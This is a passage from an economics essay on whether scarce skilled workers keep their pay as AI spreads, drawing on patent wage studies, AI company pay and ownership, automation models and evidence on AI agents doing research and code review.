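With an even split, $b$ is one half and she earns $2.5 million. The table shows her pay, in millions of dollars a year, under different circumstances.

| | Joint value | Company without her | She without the company | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A rival offers her 3 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| A non-compete clause keeps her out of the industry | 10 | 6 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
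| The company doubles its computing power | 20 | 12 | 1 | 4.5 |
| A nearly equal replacement appears | 10 | 8.8 | 1 | 1.1 |

In the competitive model, if two companies with the same robots and computers bid for an inventor whose marginal product is $4 million, her pay rises to that amount. A non-compete clause prevents this by stopping her from joining the rival company. California courts refuse to enforce almost all such clauses, which helps AI researchers there move between companies.

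More computing power raises her pay if it makes her ideas more valuable, as in the table. But she can't train large models without thousands of chips, so her outside option is poor if only one company has them. The computers might also let a less talented person do nearly as well, which would lower her pay towards $1.1 million. Her pay varies across the rows of the table while her skill stays the same, so pay alone is a poor measure of skill.

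### Finnish inventors and their colleagues

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2018), in *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, studied whose wages rise when a firm applies for a patent. They linked Finnish patent applications to income and employment records for 1988 to 2012. They matched each inventor, and each colleague who never invented, to a similar person who had never worked alongside an inventor. They matched on education, age, region, industry, firm size and scores from the army's intelligence test, which limits the study to men born in 1961 or later.

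After the patent application, inventors earned about 5 per cent more than they would have otherwise. White-collar and blue-collar colleagues both gained about 2 per cent. Entrepreneurs, whom the study defines as people who own at least half of the firm, gained almost 28 per cent.

Multiplying these gains by each group's size and earlier wages gives its share of the total. Entrepreneurs received 44.6 per cent, blue-collar workers 25.7 per cent, white-collar workers 21.8 per cent and inventors 7.9 per cent. The inventors' share is small mainly because firms employ few of them.

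The estimated gain for entrepreneurs is sensitive to which firms are included. When Aghion and colleagues dropped firms without a recorded number of employees, which removed a fifth of the entrepreneurs, the gain fell to about 13 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Using that estimate would reduce entrepreneurs' share to about 27 per cent and raise inventors' to about 10 per cent.

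Aghion and colleagues conclude that inventors collect less than a tenth of the total private return. Their division covers only wages, leaving out retained profit and any rise in the value of the firm's shares. Including these would probably reduce the inventors' portion further, since most of that money belongs to owners. Entrepreneurs' wages dipped several years before the patent application, perhaps because they were financing the invention by paying themselves less. If so, some of their later gain would be a return on unpaid work.

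These figures also don't measure how an invention affects workers at other firms. For example, a new robot may raise the pay of blue-collar staff at the firm that makes it by 2 per cent while replacing pickers at the firm's customers.

### Which employees gain from an American patent

A growing firm may both apply for more patents and raise pay, so wages can rise around an application for reasons other than the patent. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by comparing American firms whose first patent applications examiners initially allowed with those whose first applications they initially rejected. The firms applied between about 2001 and 2011. Those compared had applied in the same year and field of technology, and their profits and wages had followed similar trends before the decision. The median firm had 17 workers.

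Most patents are worth little, so Kline and colleagues predicted each application's value from how stock markets had reacted to patents at listed companies. Allowing an application in the top fifth by predicted value raised a firm's annual surplus, meaning wages plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation, by about $12,400 per worker, and raised annual wages by about $3,700 per worker. Workers received 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 10 to 57 cents, and the firm's owners received the rest. Less valuable patents had no detectable effect on surplus or wages, as we would expect if the patent itself caused the gains.

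The average hides large differences between employees.

| Group | Change in average annual earnings |
|---|---|
| Inventors | +$16,900 |
| Other employees | +$2,200 |
| Highest-paid quarter of the firm | +$8,100 |
| Other three quarters | None detectable |
| Men | +$5,900 |
| Women | None detectable |
| Employees who had been there since the application | +$7,800 |
| New hires | None detectable |

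Inventors made up about 9 per cent of staff. By these figures, they received roughly two-fifths of the extra wages but only about an eighth of the surplus, which is close to the Finnish result. The increase in pay for company officers, who are mostly senior managers, was large enough to account for the entire rise in wages. In firms this small, many inventors are probably officers too.

Kline and colleagues explain the pattern by the cost of replacing people. In their model, a firm can hire newcomers at the market wage $w_m$, but it has to recruit and train them. Employees who already know the work receive outside offers, and the firm pays them a higher wage $w_I$ so that fewer leave. Its best choice is

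$$w_I - w_m = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of replacing one more employee and $\eta$ measures how strongly the premium affects the number who stay. A patent makes the firm want to expand, which makes each replacement more expensive and raises the premium. Kline and colleagues estimate that employees capture about 73 per cent of their replacement cost, which was roughly a new hire's annual earnings. New hires earned about $33,000 on average, so the premium would be about $24,000.

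If a patent had shown other employers how able a firm's staff were, employees who left should have earned more in their new jobs, but their earnings did not rise. The pay gain was therefore mostly economic rent from staying at one firm. Employees who had invented nothing also shared in it. Among employees who stayed, pay rose by 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per worker, and by 48 cents when Kline and colleagues excluded inventors.

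### Gains that ordinary shareholders cannot buy

*Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2020) models an economy in which a saver who buys shares in every company still does not share in all the gains from invention. Inventors sell designs to firms and bargain for a fraction of each design's value, and the firm's shareholders keep the rest. Savers cannot buy the inventors' part in advance because people cannot sell their own skill outright, and so cannot sell a claim on ideas they have not had yet.

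Suppose a new robot design is worth $10 million after the cost of building the robots. The inventor gets $6 million and the shareholders of the firm that buys the design get $4 million. Competition from the new robots reduces the value of older ones by $5 million. Shareholders as a group therefore lose $1 million, and a saver who owns 1 per cent of every company loses $10,000, even though the economy is $5 million richer.

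In the model, shares in firms likely to acquire many new designs offer some protection, so investors accept lower average returns on them. Kogan and colleagues tested the model by estimating the value of new patents from movements in share prices. When that value rose relative to the economy, the stock market as a whole tended to do worse, fast-growing firms did better than others, and inequality of income and wealth increased. These are correlations, and they leave out patents held by private companies, but they fit the model's account of who gains.

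The model gives a good reason to separate innovators from passive investors. It gives a weaker reason to treat skilled work as a distinct input, because its innovators are households that happen to have an idea, and every household also supplies the same ordinary labour. Kogan and colleagues also use "inventors" broadly, to cover engineers, founders and executives, but also venture capitalists, who supply money as well as judgement. All of them have a claim on the gains before the public can buy shares.

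### Pay and ownership at AI companies

Leading AI companies have recently had to bid for researchers much as the rival does in the bargaining example. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary published by Brookings in early 2025, reports packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers. It quotes an unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model. Offers have since grown. Kabir (2026) writes in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and that the researcher left in September after one year. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so the headline value is a poor guide to what the researcher received.

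Company filings give a better picture of ordinary staff. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employees in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. That implies about 5,300 employees. If 100 star researchers cost $20 million a year each, the other 5,200 would still cost about $920,000 each on average. A few stars therefore cannot explain the high average, although the median could be much lower if pay among the rest is also very unequal.

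Even pay at this level is small beside the founders' holdings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates that each co-founder owns about 1.4 per cent of the company, worth about $14 billion at the price in its last private funding round. An employee on the average package would need nearly 11,000 years to earn that much. If the company listed at $2 trillion, each stake would roughly double without further work by its owner. Share options and restricted shares make up only about 1 per cent of each stake, so very little of it is recent equity pay.

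Employees can also become owners on a smaller scale. Some Anthropic staff sold shares privately to investors before the company filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing could let more of them sell.

Control can be separate from both pay and ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the founders' company, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to income. A separate trust elects the majority of the board. Other employees will receive shares that carry votes on a few matters but no right to income. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so their voting power is much greater than their claim on profit.

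Investors with early access also gained a great deal. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), about ten times Anthropic's employee costs for the third quarter. Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Ordinary savers who held Amazon shares owned a small part of the gain on Anthropic, so the barrier in Kogan and colleagues' model is incomplete.

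The cost of computing limits researchers' bargaining power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, or nearly $80 million per employee. A researcher who leaves needs another employer or investor who can pay for computing on a similar scale. The Brookings commentary argues that computing also limits researchers' influence inside these companies, because executives control the budgets for training models. But some researchers have left to found rivals, including Anthropic, so investors do sometimes provide the money.

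### Scarce skill and bargaining power

A separate factor of production should be hard to replace across the economy, not only within one firm. The American patent study mostly finds difficulty replacing workers within a firm. Employees who invented nothing gained because they knew how their firm worked, and they did not keep the gain when they changed employers. An economist can describe this by adding rents to a model of ordinary labour, without a third factor.

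Competing offers for AI researchers are better evidence for a distinct category, because they show that several companies value the same skill. But the offers go to a small group and may exaggerate how much these researchers add to output, since a company may pay partly to keep a researcher away from its rivals. That benefits the company without making the economy more productive.

The larger gains of inventors in both patent studies are harder to interpret, because an inventor may have a rare skill or may be the only person who understands a particular invention. Studying inventors who change jobs could help to separate the two explanations, since a rare skill should keep its value at another firm with similar equipment. The same test applies to Anthropic's other staff. If its recruiters and accountants would earn much less elsewhere, part of their pay is a rent from working at a successful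 company.

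## Whether skilled work stays scarce once AI can do it

Even if a researcher's skill is worth just as much to a rival company, it could still lose that value if a program learns to do the same work. The models with a scarce third factor rule this out because they hold the supply of exceptional work fixed. If computers can do such work, buying more chips increases its supply.

### Machine skill in the economy of 100

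Let $H$ be the skill that people supply and $Q$ the computing power that firms use to imitate it. If replacing one unit of skill takes $c$ units of computing power, the effective supply of skill is

$$B = H + \frac{Q}{c}.$$

If it takes $c$ units of computing power to replace one unit of skill, and each unit of computing power rents for $r$ a year, no firm will pay a person more than $cr$ a year for the same work.

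In the economy with an income of 100, doubling the productivity of capital raised the pay for a unit of skill from 1 to 1.46. Suppose computing can now supply a unit of skill for 1. Firms add machine skill until the price of a unit falls from 1.46 to 1, which takes about 10 units on top of the 40 that people supply. In the last column, better algorithms then halve the cost of machine skill.

| | Before | Better capital, no machine skill | Machine skill at 1 a unit | Machine skill at 0.5 a unit |
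|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 40 | 36.7 | 50.4 | 70.2 |
| Skilled workers | 40 | 58.3 | 40 | 20 |
| Owners of computing power | 0 | 0 | 10.4 | 15.4 |
| Owners of other capital | 20 | 18.4 | 25.2 | 35.1 |
| Total output | 100 | 113.4 | 126.0 | 140.7 |
| Labour share, skilled counted as labour | 80% | 84% | 72% | 64% |
| Labour share, skilled counted as capital | 40% | 32% | 40% | 50% |

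Skilled workers lose all their gains from better capital, and then half of their original income. Ordinary workers gain because a shortage of skill no longer holds back the rest of the economy. As machine skill gets cheaper, the labour share falls if skilled workers count as labour and rises if they count as capital.

Ordinary workers do this well only because the machines can replace engineers but not pickers. The calculation also assumes that competition keeps AI companies from charging more than the computing cost.

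The price of skill takes time to fall because firms have to build the chips first. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh describe what happens when AI can suddenly do a new set of tasks. While chips are scarce, a chip earns as much as the labour it replaces, and wages fall as firms install more. Once chips have replaced everyone in those tasks, wages start to recover, and the return on computing falls until it matches the return on other capital.

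### A worker's value in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if society develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the know-how to turn computing power into any work that people now do. He assumes that computing power then grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, logistics and advancing science. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality and design as examples. Skilled workers do both kinds, since a scientist does bottleneck work and a designer may do supplementary work.

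Restrepo proves that computers eventually work on every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them on some. If people alone did one bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while computers expanded the output of the others, and its price would rise until automating it was worth the computing power. Supplementary work may stay with people because it never becomes valuable enough to automate.

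If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right),$$

where $A$ is the output from one unit of computing power and $H(s)$ is the number of people with skill $s$. $\text{CEU}(s)$, the skill's compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replace one such person in the most computationally demanding task she can do. Her wage is $A \times \text{CEU}(s)$, the value of the computing power that she saves. If the chips that could replace an engineer cost $60,000 a year to rent, she earns $60,000, however rich the economy becomes. People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than the cost of replacing them.

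Wages stay positive, but labour's share of income falls towards zero because people's computing equivalent is fixed while total computing power grows. When computers have 99 times the computing power of all workers combined, labour receives 1 per cent of income. Restrepo puts a human brain at somewhere between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second and the world's computers at $10^{21}$, an estimate from 2023. On those figures, eight billion people have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the machines. If the machines' computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, a recent estimate for AI chips, it would match people's in roughly 8 to 13 years. Both the growth rate and the comparison with brains could easily be wrong, so this is only a rough estimate.

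Restrepo also shows that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. Suppose 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they did before AGI. The zone would gain output equal to their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. If the move raised total output, a competitive economy would already have made it, so current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. This holds for workers as a group, so some individual workers could still earn less than before.

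People with rare skills could lose the most pay. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 because nobody has an algorithm for the last of her tasks that isn't automated. If an algorithm appears that can do it with $60,000 of computing, her pay immediately drops to $60,000. If the algorithm already exists and only chips are scarce, firms wait to automate the task until the computing costs no more than she does, so her pay doesn't drop suddenly.

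Wages in Restrepo's model depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the computing power needed to replace a person settles at a positive level. If algorithms kept improving indefinitely, the limit on that person's wage would keep falling, as in the last column of the table. The second is about whether AI does scientific research. When he lets it, better technology makes each unit of computing power more productive, so wages grow, but output grows faster and labour's share still shrinks.

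### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh reach a more pessimistic result by tracking wages during the transition to full automation. In their model, production combines many complementary tasks, and capital can do a growing fraction of them. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation raises wages through a productivity effect and lowers them through a displacement effect.

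In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. If people did every task, the wage would be 1. As automation spreads, the wage rises to nearly 7 when a little over 80 per cent of tasks are automated. It then falls by about 85 per cent, back to 1, by the time 91 per cent of tasks are automated, while output grows by about a third. At that point labour is no longer scarce and earns the same as capital, although people still do some tasks that machines can't.

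This is compatible with Restrepo's proof, which compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. Here too, the final wage equals the wage before any automation, but workers who had been earning 7 are still worse off than they were.

More capital makes labour scarce again, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if some tasks always remain for people, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year makes wages grow by 2 per cent a year in the long run. Wages grow fastest when 9 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year. Above 18 per cent, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse. These figures depend on the chosen parameter values and illustrate the mechanism. They are not forecasts.

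Scarce resources that nobody can produce, such as land or minerals, would be a third factor alongside labour and capital, and they make the outcome worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource 10 per cent of income in their slowest scenario, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising forever, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed resource lowers the return on further investment, so people stop adding capital before there is enough to keep labour scarce. Restrepo's guarantee also fails, because workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and minerals.

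Skilled workers may stay scarce the longest. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in the most complex task they can do, workers whose tasks have all been automated earn only what capital earns, while the rest may earn more and more. But fewer and fewer workers remain in that better-paid group, and those with more human capital lose more when their work is automated.

### Buying talent

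Exceptional work is hard to buy today, even with a lot of money. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. An investor who isn't an expert can rarely tell who the best engineers are. Such engineers are also scarce, and many care more about the project than about getting the highest salary.

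Full automation would remove most of these obstacles. An investor might still struggle to judge which AI was best, but once one was known to work well, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a copy. A person with talent and no money would then have little to offer an investor. Today she can exchange her talent for part of a company, which is how many founders become rich.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think Piketty was wrong that accumulating capital has widened inequality in the past. Extra capital was of little use without more workers to use it, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would end this correction, and capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent.

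Income would then be distributed roughly as wealth is. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42 and wealth 0.75. Shares in listed companies score above 0.9. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa.

The gap could keep widening, because rich people save more and have access to better investments. If one family earned 10 per cent a year and another 7 per cent, and both reinvested everything, the ratio of their fortunes would quadruple in 50 years. New founders now interrupt this process, since part of each new fortune goes to them instead of to the largest investors of the past. Trammell and Patel expect this interruption to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which are capital that owners can leave to their heirs.

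In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share will go to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then keep inequality from becoming extreme. The distinction is useful because incomes could be equal even with a labour share of zero, if everyone owned the same amount of capital.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments of this kind often rest on unstated assumptions. One may be that today's owners will keep what they own. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AIs will understand new kinds of capital better than people do and will end up owning most of it. If so, the heirs of today's rich would lose too, but skilled work would not become scarce again.

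### Work that people want other people to do

Trammell himself considers a stronger objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which is that some goods are valuable partly because a person makes them. A robot might play the violin perfectly, but many people would still pay to hear a human. As machine-made goods become abundant, people might spend most of their income on the few things only humans can provide.

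He shows that even a weak preference could be enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction from $K$ units of machine-made goods and $L$ units of human work is

$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}).$$

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work. But prices depend on the satisfaction from one more unit, which for machine-made goods falls quickly as their quantity, $K$, grows. With one unit of human work, labour receives 12 per cent of spending when $K$ is 2, 52 per cent when it is 5 and 99 per cent when it is 10.

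Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall, because other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and patented products. Lawsuits and wars could absorb any amount of machine work, because success depends on having more of it than the other side. Human work also takes up the customer's time, so someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if the ride is free.

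His best argument is that the formula holds the list of machine-made goods fixed. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of the US soft drink market in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because other companies kept inventing new drinks rather than making more of a single rival. AI could invent new goods much faster. The argument is persuasive for most products but less so for sport and live music, where a human performer may be what the audience is paying for.

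Even if Trammell is wrong, the objection barely applies to engineers and researchers, because hardly anyone cares whether a human wrote the control software for a warehouse. The skills that stayed scarce would be those of musicians, athletes and perhaps therapists, few of whom appear in models of a third factor.

### When AI does most research but not all

Before AI can do all of a researcher's work, it may make her more valuable. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks that each take her the same amount of time, and AI learns to do nine of them almost for free. She could now finish ten projects in the time one used to take. But each project also needs an experiment that uses many chips. If the company has enough chips for only two experiments, she can finish only two projects, and her output is limited by chips rather than by her time.

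Her pay therefore depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. σ is high if careful thought can replace experiments and low if every idea needs a large test. The table shows her pay, relative to a starting level of 1, after AI increases effective research labour tenfold in each of two ways. The numbers of human researchers and chips for experiments stay fixed, as does the value of a unit of research, and researchers and chips each start with half of research spending.

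| σ | AI helps, and each researcher does ten times as much | AI copies do the whole job, nine for every researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

AI that fully copies a researcher lowers her pay whatever the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, $\sigma$. AI that only helps her can multiply her pay or cut it by two-thirds. A 1 per cent rise in her productivity changes her pay by $1 - s_K/\sigma$ per cent, where $s_K$ is computing's share of research spending, so her pay rises only if $\sigma$ is greater than $s_K$. The same rule determined whether ordinary workers gained from better robots in the model with a scarce third factor, but here the scarce factor is chips rather than exceptional people.

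*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If computing makes up the rest, AI assistance raises researchers' pay only when σ exceeds about two-thirds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, so how far the companies shifted from researchers to computing should indicate the elasticity. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

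They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the largest in use, the relevant price is that of a whole experiment, which rose faster than wages even as each calculation became cheaper. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

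Neither estimate is reliable. The first fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. The second has a worse problem, because they had no direct data on computing for research and assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose substitution they want to measure. They admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The split was very different at OpenAI in 2024, where Cunningham and colleagues cite about 90 per cent of research and development computing going to work other than final training runs.

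Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment in which companies gave teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone barely sped up progress, labour and computing power would be strong complements.

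The elasticity also doesn't measure how long there will be research tasks that only people can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both increases the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing and shrinks the fraction of tasks that only people can do. If each 1 per cent improvement shrinks that fraction by half a per cent, a fourfold improvement halves it. The fraction never reaches zero, but not every researcher will necessarily be paid well. Researchers whose tasks AI can now do will compete for those that remain, so high pay will last only for tasks that few of them can do. Choosing which problems are worth pursuing might be such a task, if AI is slow to learn it.

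## Evidence on AI and the demand for skilled workers

Data from AI companies and software firms now give some idea which skilled work AI is slow to learn. We can also use them to roughly test the classifications, because each usually comes with an assumption about how AI affects skilled work. Economists who count skilled workers as labour often assume that AI can replace them, as it replaces coders in Jackson and Kanik's model. Those who count them as capital tend to assume that AI makes their skill more productive. In a model that treats them as a scarce third factor, AI makes other inputs cheaper but cannot do the skilled workers' own work.

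| Skilled workers count as | Their pay | Hiring | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour that AI can replace | Falls | Falls in the jobs AI can do | Grows roughly in line with the work AI does |
| Capital that AI improves | Rises | Rises as more people train | Grows roughly in line with the work AI does |
| A scarce third factor | Rises fastest | Firms compete for the same few people | Grows much more slowly than the work AI does |

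The evidence bears on these assumptions, not on whether skilled workers are labelled labour or capital. Krusell and colleagues, for example, count graduates as labour but predict that better equipment raises their pay.

Most of the evidence concerns how well people and AI perform tasks, which does not settle what happens to jobs or pay. Suppose AI lets each programmer finish twice as much software, and competition halves its price. Firms then need a quarter fewer programmers if customers buy 50 per cent more software, but 50 per cent more programmers if customers buy three times as much. Pay then depends on how many other people can learn the work.

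### Research at AI companies

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. The rate in March was 23 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) takes these figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November.

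OpenAI had described its method in a September report. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out favours work with a clear right answer, whereas human judgement probably matters most where success is hard to define. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during the year, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task. Success varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

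A success rate of 46 per cent is useful only if failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. Before subtracting the time she spends checking, she saves an average of 83 minutes at October's success rate, up from 41 minutes at March's. If checking takes an hour, delegating would have lost her 19 minutes in March and saved her 23 minutes in October.

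Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This index measures how much of the work AI does, not how often AI succeeds. It weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measures for the public to follow. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research but did not work fully autonomously on any of it.

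If Claude removed 26 per cent of the human work and changed nothing else, the same staff could do about 35 per cent more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a larger acceleration, with Anthropic's models improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this. The two figures are compatible, because AI also helps with work it does not lead. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

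People still make most of the decisions about what to do next at both companies. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed someone to intervene. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that researchers' advantage in ideas would last. At Anthropic, Claude matched researchers' judgement about the next step at difficult points in a project 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its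 own code*. So AI is also learning to choose what to do next, a skill that might have kept researchers scarce.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. This suggests that agents can replace much of what colleagues do, though respondents may not have imagined being cut themselves. The question was hypothetical, and the answers do not show that OpenAI has hired fewer researchers.

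Spending has changed more visibly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or about $50,000 over 21 working days, up from a little over $600 a day in mid-August. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, but if spending on agents grows faster than salaries, the share of research spending that goes to people falls even if nobody loses a job.

### From code to finished software

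Programmers offer a better test of whether more activity leads to more output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company counted *pull requests*, or proposed changes to its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly total rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

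AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using other developers' output in the same month to remove company-wide trends. They estimated that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, because the methods attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the date rather than to AI. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

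A pull request is still some way from a usable product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

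| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Their explanation is that each stage of production needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which makes them strong complements. To see what this implies, let $W$ be the amount of code written and $H$ the human effort spent checking and releasing it, with each receiving half of the income at first. Output is then

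$$Y = \left[0.5\,W^{-3} + 0.5\,H^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}.$$

If $W$ rises 2.8-fold and $H$ stays the same, output grows by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited free code would raise output by only 26 per cent. If each input earns its marginal product, income from checking rises to 2.4 times its original level, while income from writing falls by 89 per cent.

Whether this makes anyone a scarce third factor depends on who can check code well. Suppose AI writes all the code and every programmer who used to write it can check it equally well. Human effort in checking then doubles, output rises by 127 per cent instead of 24 per cent, and programmers' pay rises by about two-thirds. If only a few can check well, they receive most of the gain. The small rise in releases suggests that programmers have not switched to checking so easily. But the elasticity of 0.25 measures how much production needs human effort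 of any kind, so it does not support the similar figure of 0.33 that Benzell and colleagues chose for exceptional people.

The gap could also have causes other than a shortage of skill. A release may now contain more features than before, in which case counting releases understates the growth in output. Customers may also have limited time to find and try new software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The share of apps with almost no users rose. The additional apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet, but the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

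### Software that reviews software

A bottleneck can disappear if AI learns to do that work too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

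Developers did not have to undo changes more often as a result. This is mildly encouraging for automated review, but the rate of undone changes mostly reflects failures that people notice quickly. A poor design may cause trouble only years later, when someone tries to change it.

Software teams disagree about whether people should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers think a person must remain accountable at every step. Demand for skilled reviewers therefore depends partly on how much risk a company will accept, and a games studio might stop using them long before a maker of medical devices does.

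### Ideas that need a laboratory

Outside software, checking an idea often requires a laboratory. If AI helps a biologist think of new hypotheses but not run her experiments, her backlog of untested hypotheses grows and testing becomes the bottleneck.

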